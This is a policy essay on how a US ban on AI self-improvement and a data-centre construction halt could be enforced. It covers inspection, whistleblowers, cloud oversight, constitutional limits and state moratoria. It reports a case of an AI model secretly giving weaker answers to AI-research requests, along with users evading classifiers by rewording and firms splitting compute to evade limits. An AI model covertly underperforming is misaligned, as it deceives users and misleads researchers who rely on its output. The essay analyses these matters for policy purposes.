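Companies have good reason to be careful about which inspectors they admit. An inspector who learned how one developer trained its best model could save a competitor months of work, even just by mentioning that a certain idea had failed. Bank regulators face a similar problem and restrict what examiners can disclose. Congress could make leaks a crime and forbid inspectors to join a rival company for a year or two, but a long ban on other employment would make inspectors harder to recruit.

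A regulator that collected the secrets of every frontier company would also be an attractive target for spies. Leaving the records with the companies and letting inspectors read them there would be safer. To make later tampering detectable, each company could send the regulator a daily digital fingerprint of its logs, which is a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. The regulator could then check that a log was unchanged without keeping a copy. A fingerprint would not help if the log was false or incomplete from the start.

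The shortage of qualified people may be harder to overcome. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, says evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. The people best able to recognise a new training method are often those AI companies most want to hire. Most federal salaries stop at about $200,000 a year, well below what experienced researchers can earn at those companies. Congress already lets bank regulators pay more than the normal scale and could allow the same for AI inspectors.

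Only some of the inspectors would need to be leading researchers. Accountants could compare chip and electricity records, and security engineers could test whether logs were complete. The researchers, who are scarce, could then concentrate on the computing jobs that the others found suspicious.

### Protected whistleblowers

An employee may know about an illegal project that appears in no official record, so whistleblowers are the best protection against false records, especially if the deception requires many people to cooperate. Some of the employees who signed the open letter about pressure to race might well report a company that broke a ban.

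SB 53 protects some employees who report a serious danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53, to the authorities or to a manager who can investigate. They are covered only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs training experiments might not be covered, and neither might a contractor. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

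A ban on self-improvement would widen whistleblower protection. California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a suspected breach of state or federal law to a government agency. Automating AI research is currently legal, so an employee who reports it has to argue that it creates a danger or breaks some other rule. If Congress banned it, the employee would only need to reasonably believe that the company was breaking the ban. Employees in other states would still depend on rules that vary in what they cover, unless Congress included protection in the ban. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

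Employees may also stay silent for fear of losing money. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements put departing employees at risk of losing shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Congress could forbid such terms and reward whistleblowers. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in large cases. At those rates, an informant would receive at least $100 million from a $1 billion fine, which might be more than the value of the shares they stood to lose.

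Whistleblowers become less useful as AI takes over the work. Any member of a hundred-person secret project can report it, but there are far fewer potential informants if three people direct a thousand AI agents. Recursive self-improvement is therefore likely to weaken this form of monitoring when regulators need it most.

### The power to stop a run

At present, a company normally decides for itself whether to stop a training run or a set of experiments. Its engineers have the controls and the records of what is running. To stop the work, a federal agency with no specific power over AI research would probably have to persuade a court that the company was breaking some other law, which could take longer than the research.

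Stopping a run costs less than closing a power station. Companies regularly save copies of a model during training, so they can restart after a fault without losing much work. Stopping the 40,000-chip training run in the example above for 72 hours would waste about $5.8 million, at $2 a chip-hour. Cancelling the whole 200-change project would waste at most $200,000.

These costs are low enough that Congress could let an inspector order a short stop on reasonable suspicion and require a court to approve any extension. An agency would then be less likely to hesitate as the nuclear regulator did at Davis-Besse. Repeated mistaken stops could still damage a company in a close race, so companies would need a quick way to appeal.

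An order to stop a training run would also have to cover later runs, because the company could move the model to another cluster and reuse any changes it had already found to work. An inspector would need the power to freeze the relevant files and results as well as the chips. If the cluster were abroad, that power would depend on the other country's cooperation.

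## Whether private use of AI models can be monitored

If a ban on recursive self-improvement applied only to the staff of frontier companies, anyone else could still use a capable model for AI research. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further by forbidding anyone to possess a system that can automate or greatly accelerate such research, so it could apply to a student who downloaded one as well as to OpenAI. A limit of 10^23 operations a month on AI-run experiments would affect far fewer people, but the authorities would still need a way to find them. How likely they are to succeed depends mostly on who runs the model and who owns the chips.

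### A customer of a frontier company

A firm might pay to use a frontier company's best model to design training experiments, which the firm then runs on its own chips. The frontier company can log the firm's requests, as it does those of its own staff, and it also has the firm's payment details. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the model's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

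But the frontier company cannot see the firm's chips, so it does not know whether the experiments use 10^20 operations or 10^24. To enforce a ban against such customers, Congress would have to require frontier companies to look for forbidden research and report suspicious accounts. Inspectors would also need the power to check a customer's own computers.

Customers like this could greatly affect frontier AI development. A rival developer with plenty of chips could automate its research using a better model than its own. And if the ban covered only a frontier company's own staff, the company could sell access to a friendly research firm and buy the results. A ban therefore has to cover customers' use as well as internal use, even if its only purpose is to restrain the largest companies.

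### The Claude Fable 5 episode

Anthropic has already tried to restrict this kind of private use. It released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, a document about the model's abilities and safeguards. According to the card, the model would give weaker help with frontier AI development, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that spread a training run across many chips. Anthropic estimated, in the original wording quoted by Willison, that the limits would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

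Fable 5 notified users when they triggered its safeguards on hacking and biology, but not when they triggered this safeguard. The model would still answer, but less well. Anthropic could weaken the answers by altering the user's request, adding a signal to the model's internal calculations, or attaching a small set of extra parameters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly.

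Anthropic's terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models. The company said that enforcing this ban automatically would avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break it. It worried that other developers might build equally dangerous systems without adequate safeguards.

Protests began within hours, some from AI-safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the loss of access "appalling" and the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball wrote that this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, joked that the model would help with Alzheimer's research until it reached "the AI part of it".

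The next day Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the limits visible, but it kept them in place. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that Anthropic also defended the limits on national-security grounds and said they were meant to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their own chips. A flagged request now goes to a weaker Claude model, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* shows that the restriction still applied to the later Fable 5.1.

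The reviewer in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep rivals from building frontier models with its best product, and objected only to the secrecy. That may be fair for a private company, which can choose its customers. It would be more troubling if Congress relied on frontier companies to enforce a ban, because each would then decide which of its competitors' requests were illegal.

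The episode shows that a company can use classifiers to screen a huge service for AI research. These are smaller AI systems that check every request. They also check the files and web pages that the model reads, so a user can trigger one with text that somebody else wrote. Classifiers can recognise a request's topic more easily than its purpose. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns programmers that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the frontier-development category.

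Any regulator would share the difficulty that Anthropic gives as its reason for secrecy. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company says that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it. It says a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms, because people do not know when they have got past it. Anthropic's help page tells users that editing a flagged message often helps, advice that is as useful to people whose messages were correctly flagged as to those flagged by mistake.

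False alarms are a much bigger problem for a criminal law than for a product. Suppose customers send 100 million requests a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is for forbidden research. If a classifier catches 90 per cent of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the rest, it produces 900 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. Only about 8 per cent of the flagged requests are forbidden. That may be tolerable if a false alarm means a slightly worse answer, but a single flag is far too little evidence to accuse anyone of a crime. Hundreds of flags on one account in a month would be a better reason to investigate.

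Anthropic says this classifier is among its most accurate. As of September 2026, it charges customers for requests that the classifier blocks before the model answers, a policy it applies only to categories where it measures few false alarms. Anthropic made those measurements itself, and they cover a narrow set of tasks, such as designing chips. A ban on letting AI choose and run training experiments would cover more ordinary work, so screening for it would probably wrongly flag more people.

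Users had accepted Anthropic's terms but had not agreed to receive deliberately weakened answers that looked normal. A safety researcher who relied on those answers might have published a false result. A law could require companies to notify users whenever they refused or weakened an answer. That would be fairer, but it would also give people information they need to evade the ban.

### Not knowing who the customer is

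Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The order concerned a way to get round the model's hacking safeguards, not the hidden limits. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it shut the model off for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

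The order shows that the government can restrict private use very quickly if it is willing to restrict more than it needs to. More selective restrictions require companies to know more about their customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls on their users' nationality. A ban on self-improvement would not depend on nationality, but the authorities would still have to link an account to a real person or firm, and to any other accounts the same firm controlled.

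### A start-up that rents its computers

Suppose a start-up downloads an open-weight model, rents chips from a cloud provider and has AI agents run experiments on how to train a better model, which it plans to publish. Nobody screens the agents' requests, because the start-up runs the model itself. The cloud provider knows who pays, how many chips the start-up uses and for how long. It does not normally inspect what the chips are computing, and customers can use encryption to make inspection difficult.

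At $2 a chip-hour, 10^23 operations cost about $140,000, so even a small start-up could exceed the monthly limit. Performing that many operations in a month takes about 96 chips. Because the experiments are separate jobs, the start-up could hide the total by renting 14 chips from each of seven providers, each of which would see only a seventh of the work. To find the total, a regulator would have to combine all seven providers' records and discover that the accounts belonged to one firm.

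In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make American cloud providers, and foreign resellers of their services, verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks must verify theirs. Providers would also have to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*.

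The proposed rule (Justia, 2024) cites two presidential orders. A January 2021 order called for the identity checks, and President Biden's order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, called for the reports on AI training. AGORA's database of AI laws lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025 (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*). Even if enacted, the rule would do little to help enforce a domestic ban, because it would not cover American customers.

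Export controls have a similar gap. As of July 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced American chip could generally still rent one in another country, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). But a cloud provider may need a licence if it knows that a Chinese company's model is linked to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, according to guidance described by Kharon, a firm that researches trade and sanctions risks.

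The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' rental of chips as well as exports. The department would choose which chips, countries and uses to cover. Representative Mike Lawler brought the bill to the House floor on 12 January 2026 (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), and the House passed it. At the end of July it was awaiting a Senate vote. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the think tank IAPS, argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

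A weaker proposal, the Cloud Security Act, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Josh Gottheimer and the Republican John Moolenaar introduced it in June 2026. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) quotes Gottheimer as saying that adversaries should not be able to rent "what they can't buy". A provider could choose not to report a customer whose business it wanted to keep.

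Congress would need a broader law to police the start-up. Providers would have to identify every customer above a certain size, including Americans, find out who really owned each account, and report chip-hours to an agency that could add them up. The threshold would have to be low enough to cover the use of 14 chips, or firms could avoid it by dividing their work as the start-up did.

Start-ups matter less to frontier AI development than the largest companies, but some can afford a training run of 10^25 operations. If one of them publishes the resulting model, thousands of other people can use it for their own research. Rules on cloud computing would work best against the largest training runs, because few providers can rent out thousands of linked chips and a customer who needs them together cannot easily split the order.

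### A person with their own machines

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own chips is much harder to monitor, because no provider sees their requests or experiments. The chip seller may have a receipt, the website that supplied the model may have a download record, and the electricity company has meter readings, but none of these shows what the person is doing.

Electricity use might reveal a large installation. Eight data-centre chips at 2 kilowatts each would draw 16 kilowatts day and night, about 13 times as much as an average American home. One chip would be no more noticeable than an electric heater. To be sure of finding people who run AI models at home, the government would have to register chip sales or let officials search homes on fairly weak evidence.

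For now, any one such person poses little danger. Eight chips running for 30 days perform about 8 × 10^21 operations, which is 8 per cent of the monthly limit. A company with 100,000 chips has 12,500 times as much compute. The person might still find a clever method that needs little testing and post it online, where a larger developer could use it. But people have always been able to do that without AI, and preventing it by searching every home that has a powerful computer would be very expensive.

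### What open-weight models do to the rules

Rules that depend on a provider have limited effect on open-weight models. Anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards with a little extra training, and the developer cannot switch off or recall that copy. Even if Congress banned a model, copies would remain on private computers and foreign servers.

The government issued its June order after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic then tested other models and says that all of them could reproduce the exploit, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models. Anthropic had an interest in showing that its product was not unusually dangerous. If its tests were right, attackers could still get the same help from other models during the more than two weeks that Fable 5 was shut down.

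Screening by frontier companies is useful as long as their models are better than the ones people can download. If the best open-weight models are eight months behind, a research task that Anthropic blocks today will be possible without screening in eight months. A ban could shorten that delay, since developers abroad would be more likely to catch up with American companies that had stopped.

Congress could forbid American developers to publish new models above a certain level of ability at AI research. This would reduce the supply of such models, and it would be easier to enforce than a ban on downloading them, because developers usually announce their models. It would not affect foreign developers, and it might conflict with the constitutional right to free speech.

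### Searches and other people's records

The Fourth Amendment protects Americans against unreasonable searches by the government, so it does not stop a company from screening its own service. But if a law forced the company to search on the government's behalf, a defendant could argue that the company had become an agent of the state and needed a warrant. Federal law on child sexual abuse images avoids this problem by requiring online services to report the images they find but not to search for them. The Cloud Security Act's reports would avoid it for a similar reason, because they are voluntary. Neither approach does much about a company that chooses not to look.

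The US government can often get business records without a warrant. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that customers had no constitutional protection for records their bank held about them. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited this rule. The FBI had collected 127 days of location records from Timothy Carpenter's phone company, using a court order that required less evidence than a warrant. The court ruled five to four that this was a search, because such records give a detailed account of a person's life. It held that the government would generally need a warrant to get them.

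Bills for rented chips are more like bank records than location records, so a regulator could probably demand them without a warrant. But a person's conversations with an AI model may include medical worries, business plans and unfinished ideas, and a month of them could easily reveal more than a month of location records. Courts would probably require a warrant for the conversations, which would rule out routine searches of everyone's prompts for signs of AI research.

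Cloud providers have their own rights against unreasonable searches. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotels could not first ask a neutral judge to review the demand. Congress could avoid this problem by letting providers challenge an inspection before it takes place. Courts allow surprise inspections in a few closely regulated businesses, such as gun dealing. A licensed frontier developer might well count as one of these, but an ordinary cloud provider probably would not.

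Homes get the strongest protection. In 2001 the US Supreme Court ruled that police needed a warrant to point a heat detector at a house to look for lamps used to grow cannabis. They would presumably also need one to look for hot computer chips. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that a city was searching homes when it recorded their electricity use every 15 minutes. The court allowed this because the city used the data to run the grid, not to prosecute people, so an agency that searched the same data for illegal AI research would have a weaker legal case.

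### Code as speech

The main precedent for treating software as speech comes from the US government's attempt to control encryption. In the early 1990s, officials classified strong encryption software as a weapon. When Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, the State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, can be protected speech, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much power to suppress it.

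The court later withdrew this decision so that more judges could rehear the case. Before they did, the government relaxed its rules, and Bernstein never got a final ruling on them. In 2000 another appeals court also found that the First Amendment protects source code. But in 2001 a third court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did and not any idea it expressed.

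A ban on running AI experiments would probably survive a free-speech challenge, since it restricts what people do with computers. A ban on publishing a better training method would be much harder to defend, because a research paper is plainly speech. Model parameters fall in between. Researchers share them to advance science, but nobody can read billions of numbers as an explanation, so a court might treat them more like a machine than a text.

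The encryption controls also restrained companies more effectively than individuals. American software companies obeyed and sold weaker encryption abroad. But in 1991 Phil Zimmermann gave away a strong encryption program called PGP, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years but never charged him. His supporters later printed the program in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into computers.

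The US government gave up most of its export controls on encryption in 2000. By then, foreign customers could get strong encryption elsewhere, and American companies had lost sales. Open-weight models can spread in the same way. But encryption runs on almost any computer, while serious AI research still needs a lot of compute, so controlling large groups of chips might work where controlling software did not.

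### A limit that spares ordinary users

Supporters of a ban can reply that enforcing it would not require monitoring ordinary people. Sanders and Casar set the threshold for their general pause at 10^25 operations, far more than a hobbyist could use to train a model, although their ban on possessing precursor systems has no such threshold. A limit of 10^23 operations a month on AI-run experiments would also affect almost no one, since a student with one chip would need about eight years to perform that many. The authorities could monitor frontier companies, their largest customers and large cloud rentals instead of homes.

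This answers most of the objections about privacy, but only for a while, because a fixed limit weakens as methods improve and the regulator would have to keep lowering it. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for the same research by two-thirds each year. After five years the limit would have to be about 4 × 10^20 operations a month. One present-day chip can perform that many in 12 days for less than $600, so the rule would then cover the student. Methods may improve more slowly than this, but any steady improvement eventually has the same effect.

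Faster chips make private use harder to monitor. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of computers above a certain speed, which it classed as supercomputers. By 1999 Apple could advertise an ordinary desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as powerful enough to fall under the restrictions, and the government raised the limit. It could do so because computers that fast had become common. A limit on computing power for AI research would instead have to fall as methods improved, even as ordinary computers became more powerful, so a growing number of people would exceed it.

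Some of the strongest supporters of a ban accept that monitoring would not work forever. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that researchers would eventually find much more efficient methods, or that somebody would get round the ban. It proposes using the ban to buy time, perhaps decades, for biotechnology to produce much more intelligent human researchers who could build superintelligence safely.

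That plan needs a ban that lasts much longer than the extra year or two Amodei hopes to gain for safety research. For a few years, the authorities could probably rely on frontier companies and cloud providers to monitor the private use that matters most. Over decades, they would have to monitor people's own computers too, unless progress in AI methods had almost stopped.

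## Whether a construction halt can be enforced

A halt on building new data centres is much easier to police than a ban on recursive self-improvement. To open a large AI data centre, a developer has to acquire land, get permits, order transformers that can take more than two years to arrive, arrange a power supply and install cooling equipment. Most of these steps need somebody else's approval and leave records outside the company, whereas an illegal self-improvement experiment leaves traces mainly in the company's own logs. However, refitting an old building is harder to detect, and stopping half-finished projects would bring expensive lawsuits.

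### Finding the sites

The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives Epoch's full range of build times as just over one year to about 3.6 years. A regulator who bought one satellite photograph of a site each month would therefore have at least a dozen before the site opened.

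Epoch AI finds data centres through news reports, satellite images and its own earlier research. Its staff then study images, permits and company disclosures, and use models to estimate power, compute and cost, according to its *Methodology*. Cooling equipment is especially useful because large chillers are hard to hide, and the amount of heat they can remove shows roughly how much power the chips can use. For Meta's site in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch combined images of the cooling equipment with land-use maps and permits for gas turbines. TechSpot reports that Epoch estimated the site's power at 691 megawatts and its cost at $18 billion.

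*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says Epoch AI can estimate data-centre capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins". One source of error is spare equipment. If a roof holds 200 chillers that can each remove 2 megawatts of heat, the site can use 400 megawatts with all of them running, but only 320 if a fifth are spares. Both figures are far above the 20-megawatt threshold in the Sanders bill, so an error of this size would not affect whether the halt applied.

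A data centre's computing power is harder to estimate than its electricity use because it also depends on which chips are inside. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a site in Nebraska has the computing power of 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips and uses 237 megawatts. Epoch projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the site will have the computing power of 904,000 H100s and use 395 megawatts. Each megawatt would then supply 2.7 times as much computing power, so someone who measured the site's electricity use correctly but assumed the wrong chips could badly misjudge its computing power. Epoch also labels its suggestion that Google DeepMind uses the site "speculative".

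A regulator would need a more detailed method for analysing satellite images than Epoch has published. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch does not explain exactly how to analyse the images, and a company accused of illegal building would want its own experts to check the analysis.

Finding a breach does not guarantee that anyone will stop it. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center published aerial photographs of 35 gas turbines at Elon Musk's xAI data centre in Memphis, although the company had applied for a permit for only 15. Thermal images showed that most of the 35 were running. The company relied on an exemption for temporary turbines, and the county later gave it a permit for 15.

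### Who can stop construction

| Checkpoint | Who controls it | What it can stop | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning and building permits | Cities and counties | Building in one place | A neighbouring county may welcome the project |
| Environmental permits | Mostly state agencies | Gas turbines, backup generators and discharges of waste water | Sites that already have their permits |
| Grid connection | Utilities and grid operators, under state and federal regulators | Use of power from the grid | Sites with their own power plants |
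| Federal approval | Agencies such as the Army Corps of Engineers | Building on federal land or in protected wetlands | Many private sites need little or no federal approval |

Local officials have the most direct control over construction. In many places, a developer who meets the existing rules can build a data centre "by right", without a special vote. *Data Centers* (Urbano, 2026) reports that Prince William County in Virginia moved to end this in September, and that Woodford County adopted Kentucky's first permanent ban. Courts can also undo a local approval. In August 2025, a Virginia judge cancelled the rezoning for a planned complex of 37 data centres in Prince William County because the county had not properly notified the public.

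Refusing grid connections is becoming a less effective way to halt construction. In *US Grid Constraints*, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts to the industry, expects on-site power to supply well over half of new American data centres from 2028. A gas plant usually needs an air permit, so a state that wanted to stop such sites would also have to control environmental permits.

The Sanders bill would forbid the construction itself, so a developer with every permit would still have to stop. But the bill sets no fine, and the Secretary of Energy's threat to refuse future permits would do little to deter a company that needs few federal permits. The government would probably have to ask a court to order the company to stop. A 1997 Supreme Court ruling also bars Congress from forcing state or local officials to enforce a federal programme, so the Department of Energy could not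 rely on county building inspectors unless the counties agreed.

The department might not need many inspectors of its own, since much of the construction is concentrated in a few places. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) identifies 40 campuses in an advanced stage of construction, all due in 2027. Together they total more than 24 gigawatts, an average of about 600 megawatts each. Inspectors could visit all 40 every month and use satellite images to choose which smaller sites to check.

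### What state and local halts have achieved

US local governments adopted more than 300 temporary or permanent bans between 2023 and the end of June 2026, most of them in 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*). *Where the compute goes when the moratorium lands*, a blog post by the cooling company Iceotope, counts at least 42 bans between 2 June and 29 July. Other tallies are less useful for measuring enforcement. For example, the 26 California measures in *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (Ortiz, 2026) include proposals and resolutions as well as bans.

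These bans have delayed little construction. In October SemiAnalysis estimated that, of about 21 gigawatts planned in areas with moratoria, only three projects totalling about 2.3 gigawatts were likely to be delayed. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* explains that most bans did not cover a project's site, did not suspend a permit it needed, or did not affect its timeline. Some projects already had legal protection, and others would not need the suspended permit until after the ban expired. The estimate excludes a statewide pause in Texas and cannot count projects that developers never proposed because they expected a refusal.

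Temporary bans can also last longer than developers expect. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the city council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 in November to extend its moratorium until 30 June 2027. The city will not accept applications for rezoning or building permits to build, expand or operate a data centre. If other cities keep extending their bans, more projects will need permits while those permits are suspended.

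In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed LD 307, which would have been the first statewide data-centre moratorium. The bill would have stopped towns and state bodies from accepting or approving applications for data centres of 20 megawatts or more until 1 November 2027, according to w.media's *Maine’s Governor vetoes LD 307 bill that halts new data center development* (2026). Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it. *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, from her office, says she supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay.

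Some legislators had wanted to let the developers planning sites in Jay and Sanford apply for an exemption. Route Fifty's *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026) reports that Tony McDonald, one of the people behind the Jay plan, expected the moratorium to end the project. The veto removed that obstacle, and the bill's supporters were well short of the two-thirds they needed to override it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Mills did sign a separate law that denies data centres state business incentives. One popular project was enough to defeat a statewide halt that the governor otherwise supported, and members of Congress would face similar requests for exemptions from many more towns.

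New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on state permits for data centres of at least 20 megawatts on 4 June, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a narrower halt by executive order, suspending certain state environmental permits for data centres of at least 50 megawatts until officials finish studying the industry's effects. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order has no fixed deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026).

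The order also covers pending applications that the state has not yet declared complete. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the value of the halted projects at $10 billion. But Stream Data Centers still wants to build a 500-megawatt site in western New York, near the Tonawanda Seneca Nation's historic homeland. Compute Forecast's *New York Banned Data Centers—Except This Massive Project* describes the proposal as a test of whether the order can affect projects already going through local approval.

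Texas Governor Greg Abbott suspended new grid connections on 3 August while the grid operator audited planned data centres. On 21 September he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres too. The second order mattered because it also affected sites with their own gas plants. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) reports that developers had to disclose their expected use of power and water, their owners and their tax breaks.

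Two watchdog groups, FracTracker and Public Citizen, then found 35 permitting actions the agency took for data-centre projects after the order. In 14 cases the agency sped up a permit or gave it to an engineer to review, and in 11 it approved coverage for stormwater. It also certified seven estimates of emissions and published three notices to the public. Abbott's office replied that the order stopped the agency from approving permits but not from processing them (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). Even under that interpretation, developers could use the pause to prepare for when it ends.

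*Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* (Foxhall, 2026) reports that the agency had resumed its reviews by 17 November. The halt on environmental permits had lasted about eight weeks. *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (Focal News, 2026) reports that the agency soon approved a large permit for SpaceX, but that Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a new moratorium in January. If she keeps that promise, developers have about two months to get approvals.

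A longer halt in Texas could delay much more construction than the local bans have. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), published two days before the election, forecasts that Texas will supply nearly 30 per cent of US capacity added in 2028. It estimates that a halt until new state rules took effect could last close to a year.

Developers can also fight a refusal in court. In September 2025 Saline Township in Michigan refused to rezone farmland for a data centre of more than a gigawatt. The developer and the landowners sued, arguing that the township had illegally excluded a legitimate use of land. The township settled within weeks and let the project go ahead. A small town may give in because it cannot afford a long case against a company with billions of dollars, but the federal government could afford one.

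### Ways around a national halt

The easiest way for companies to respond to a construction halt would be to put newer chips into existing buildings. If Google could install chips at Omaha that matched the 2028 projection, the site would have 2.7 times its present computing capacity without needing more electricity. The Sanders bill forbids upgrading existing AI data centres, which would prohibit most such replacements. Enforcing that rule would be harder, because new chips may not change anything visible by satellite. The Secretary of Energy would have to inspect the racks or compare the equipment inside with purchase records.

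A company might instead convert an ordinary data centre or a cryptocurrency mine. Under the Sanders bill, installing AI racks in an ordinary data centre would probably count as building a new AI data centre, though a court might have to decide. If the building already contained suitable chips, its owner could switch them to AI without construction, and the bill would not prevent that.

A developer could also spread its chips across small sites. Twenty 19-megawatt sites could run about 190,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each. They would be poorly suited to a large training run but could serve customers or run research agents. The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI "at scale", whatever its size, so staying below 20 megawatts would not make this legal, though a developer could argue that the 9,500 chips at each site are not "at scale". New York's order has no such provision and would allow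 a 49-megawatt site with about 24,500 chips.

A developer could also claim that a site is for something other than AI. New York's order leaves room for such claims because it exempts data centres used mainly for purposes such as manufacturing, medical care and education. A company might rent part of a building to a hospital and argue about what "mainly" means. The Sanders bill largely avoids this dispute for large sites by covering any that exceed 20 megawatts and have liquid cooling or high-powered racks. A developer could avoid that test by using air cooling and putting a single eight-chip server in each rack, so that each rack drew less than 20 kilowatts. This would take more space and slow the connections between chips. The site would still be illegal if it ran AI at scale, but an inspector would have to find out what its computers were doing.

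The bill's ban on chip exports would make it harder to build data centres abroad instead. It covers re-exports between foreign countries and transfers within one country, so a buyer could not easily pass chips on to an AI data centre. But most advanced American-designed chips are made in Taiwan, so the ban would need to cover chips that never pass through the United States, as some existing export controls do. The ban also does not stop American companies from renting chips that are already abroad, so a company could keep its researchers in California and run their experiments in another country.

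### Compensation and federal override

Owners of halted projects would probably sue for compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. The leading case on construction moratoria concerned land around Lake Tahoe where a planning agency had stopped most building for 32 months. In 2002, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that a temporary halt does not automatically require compensation. Courts instead consider how much money the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and what kind of action the government took.

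A developer who had bought empty land would have a fairly weak claim, since the land might still be useful for something else, but one with permits and a half-finished building would have a better claim. The Sanders bill's lack of an end date would also help owners, because the court said that a moratorium lasting more than a year might deserve special scepticism. The bill does not offer compensation, but owners could still seek it in the Court of Federal Claims. That would not normally stop the halt while the case continued.

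An executive order is easier to block in court than an act of Congress. In August 2025 the Trump administration ordered work to stop on Revolution Wind, an offshore wind farm that was about 80 per cent complete. A month later a judge let work resume after the developers argued that the order was arbitrary and was costing them more than $2 million a day. Judges can strike down an agency's decision if the agency has not adequately explained it. That test would not apply to a moratorium passed by Congress, so opponents would have to rely mainly on constitutional arguments.

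Federal law overrides conflicting state law, so under a national halt Texas could not allow construction that Congress had forbidden. The bill does not cancel stricter state or local rules, so Woodford County's permanent ban could continue after the national halt ended.

Congress could also override state moratoria. President Trump could not do this by executive order alone. When he asked his advisers in December 2025 to draft a law overriding state AI rules, he told them to leave state laws on data-centre infrastructure alone, apart from general permitting reforms. He can, however, offer developers federal land, where local zoning generally does not apply. In July 2025 the Department of Energy selected four of its sites for AI data centres and power plants.

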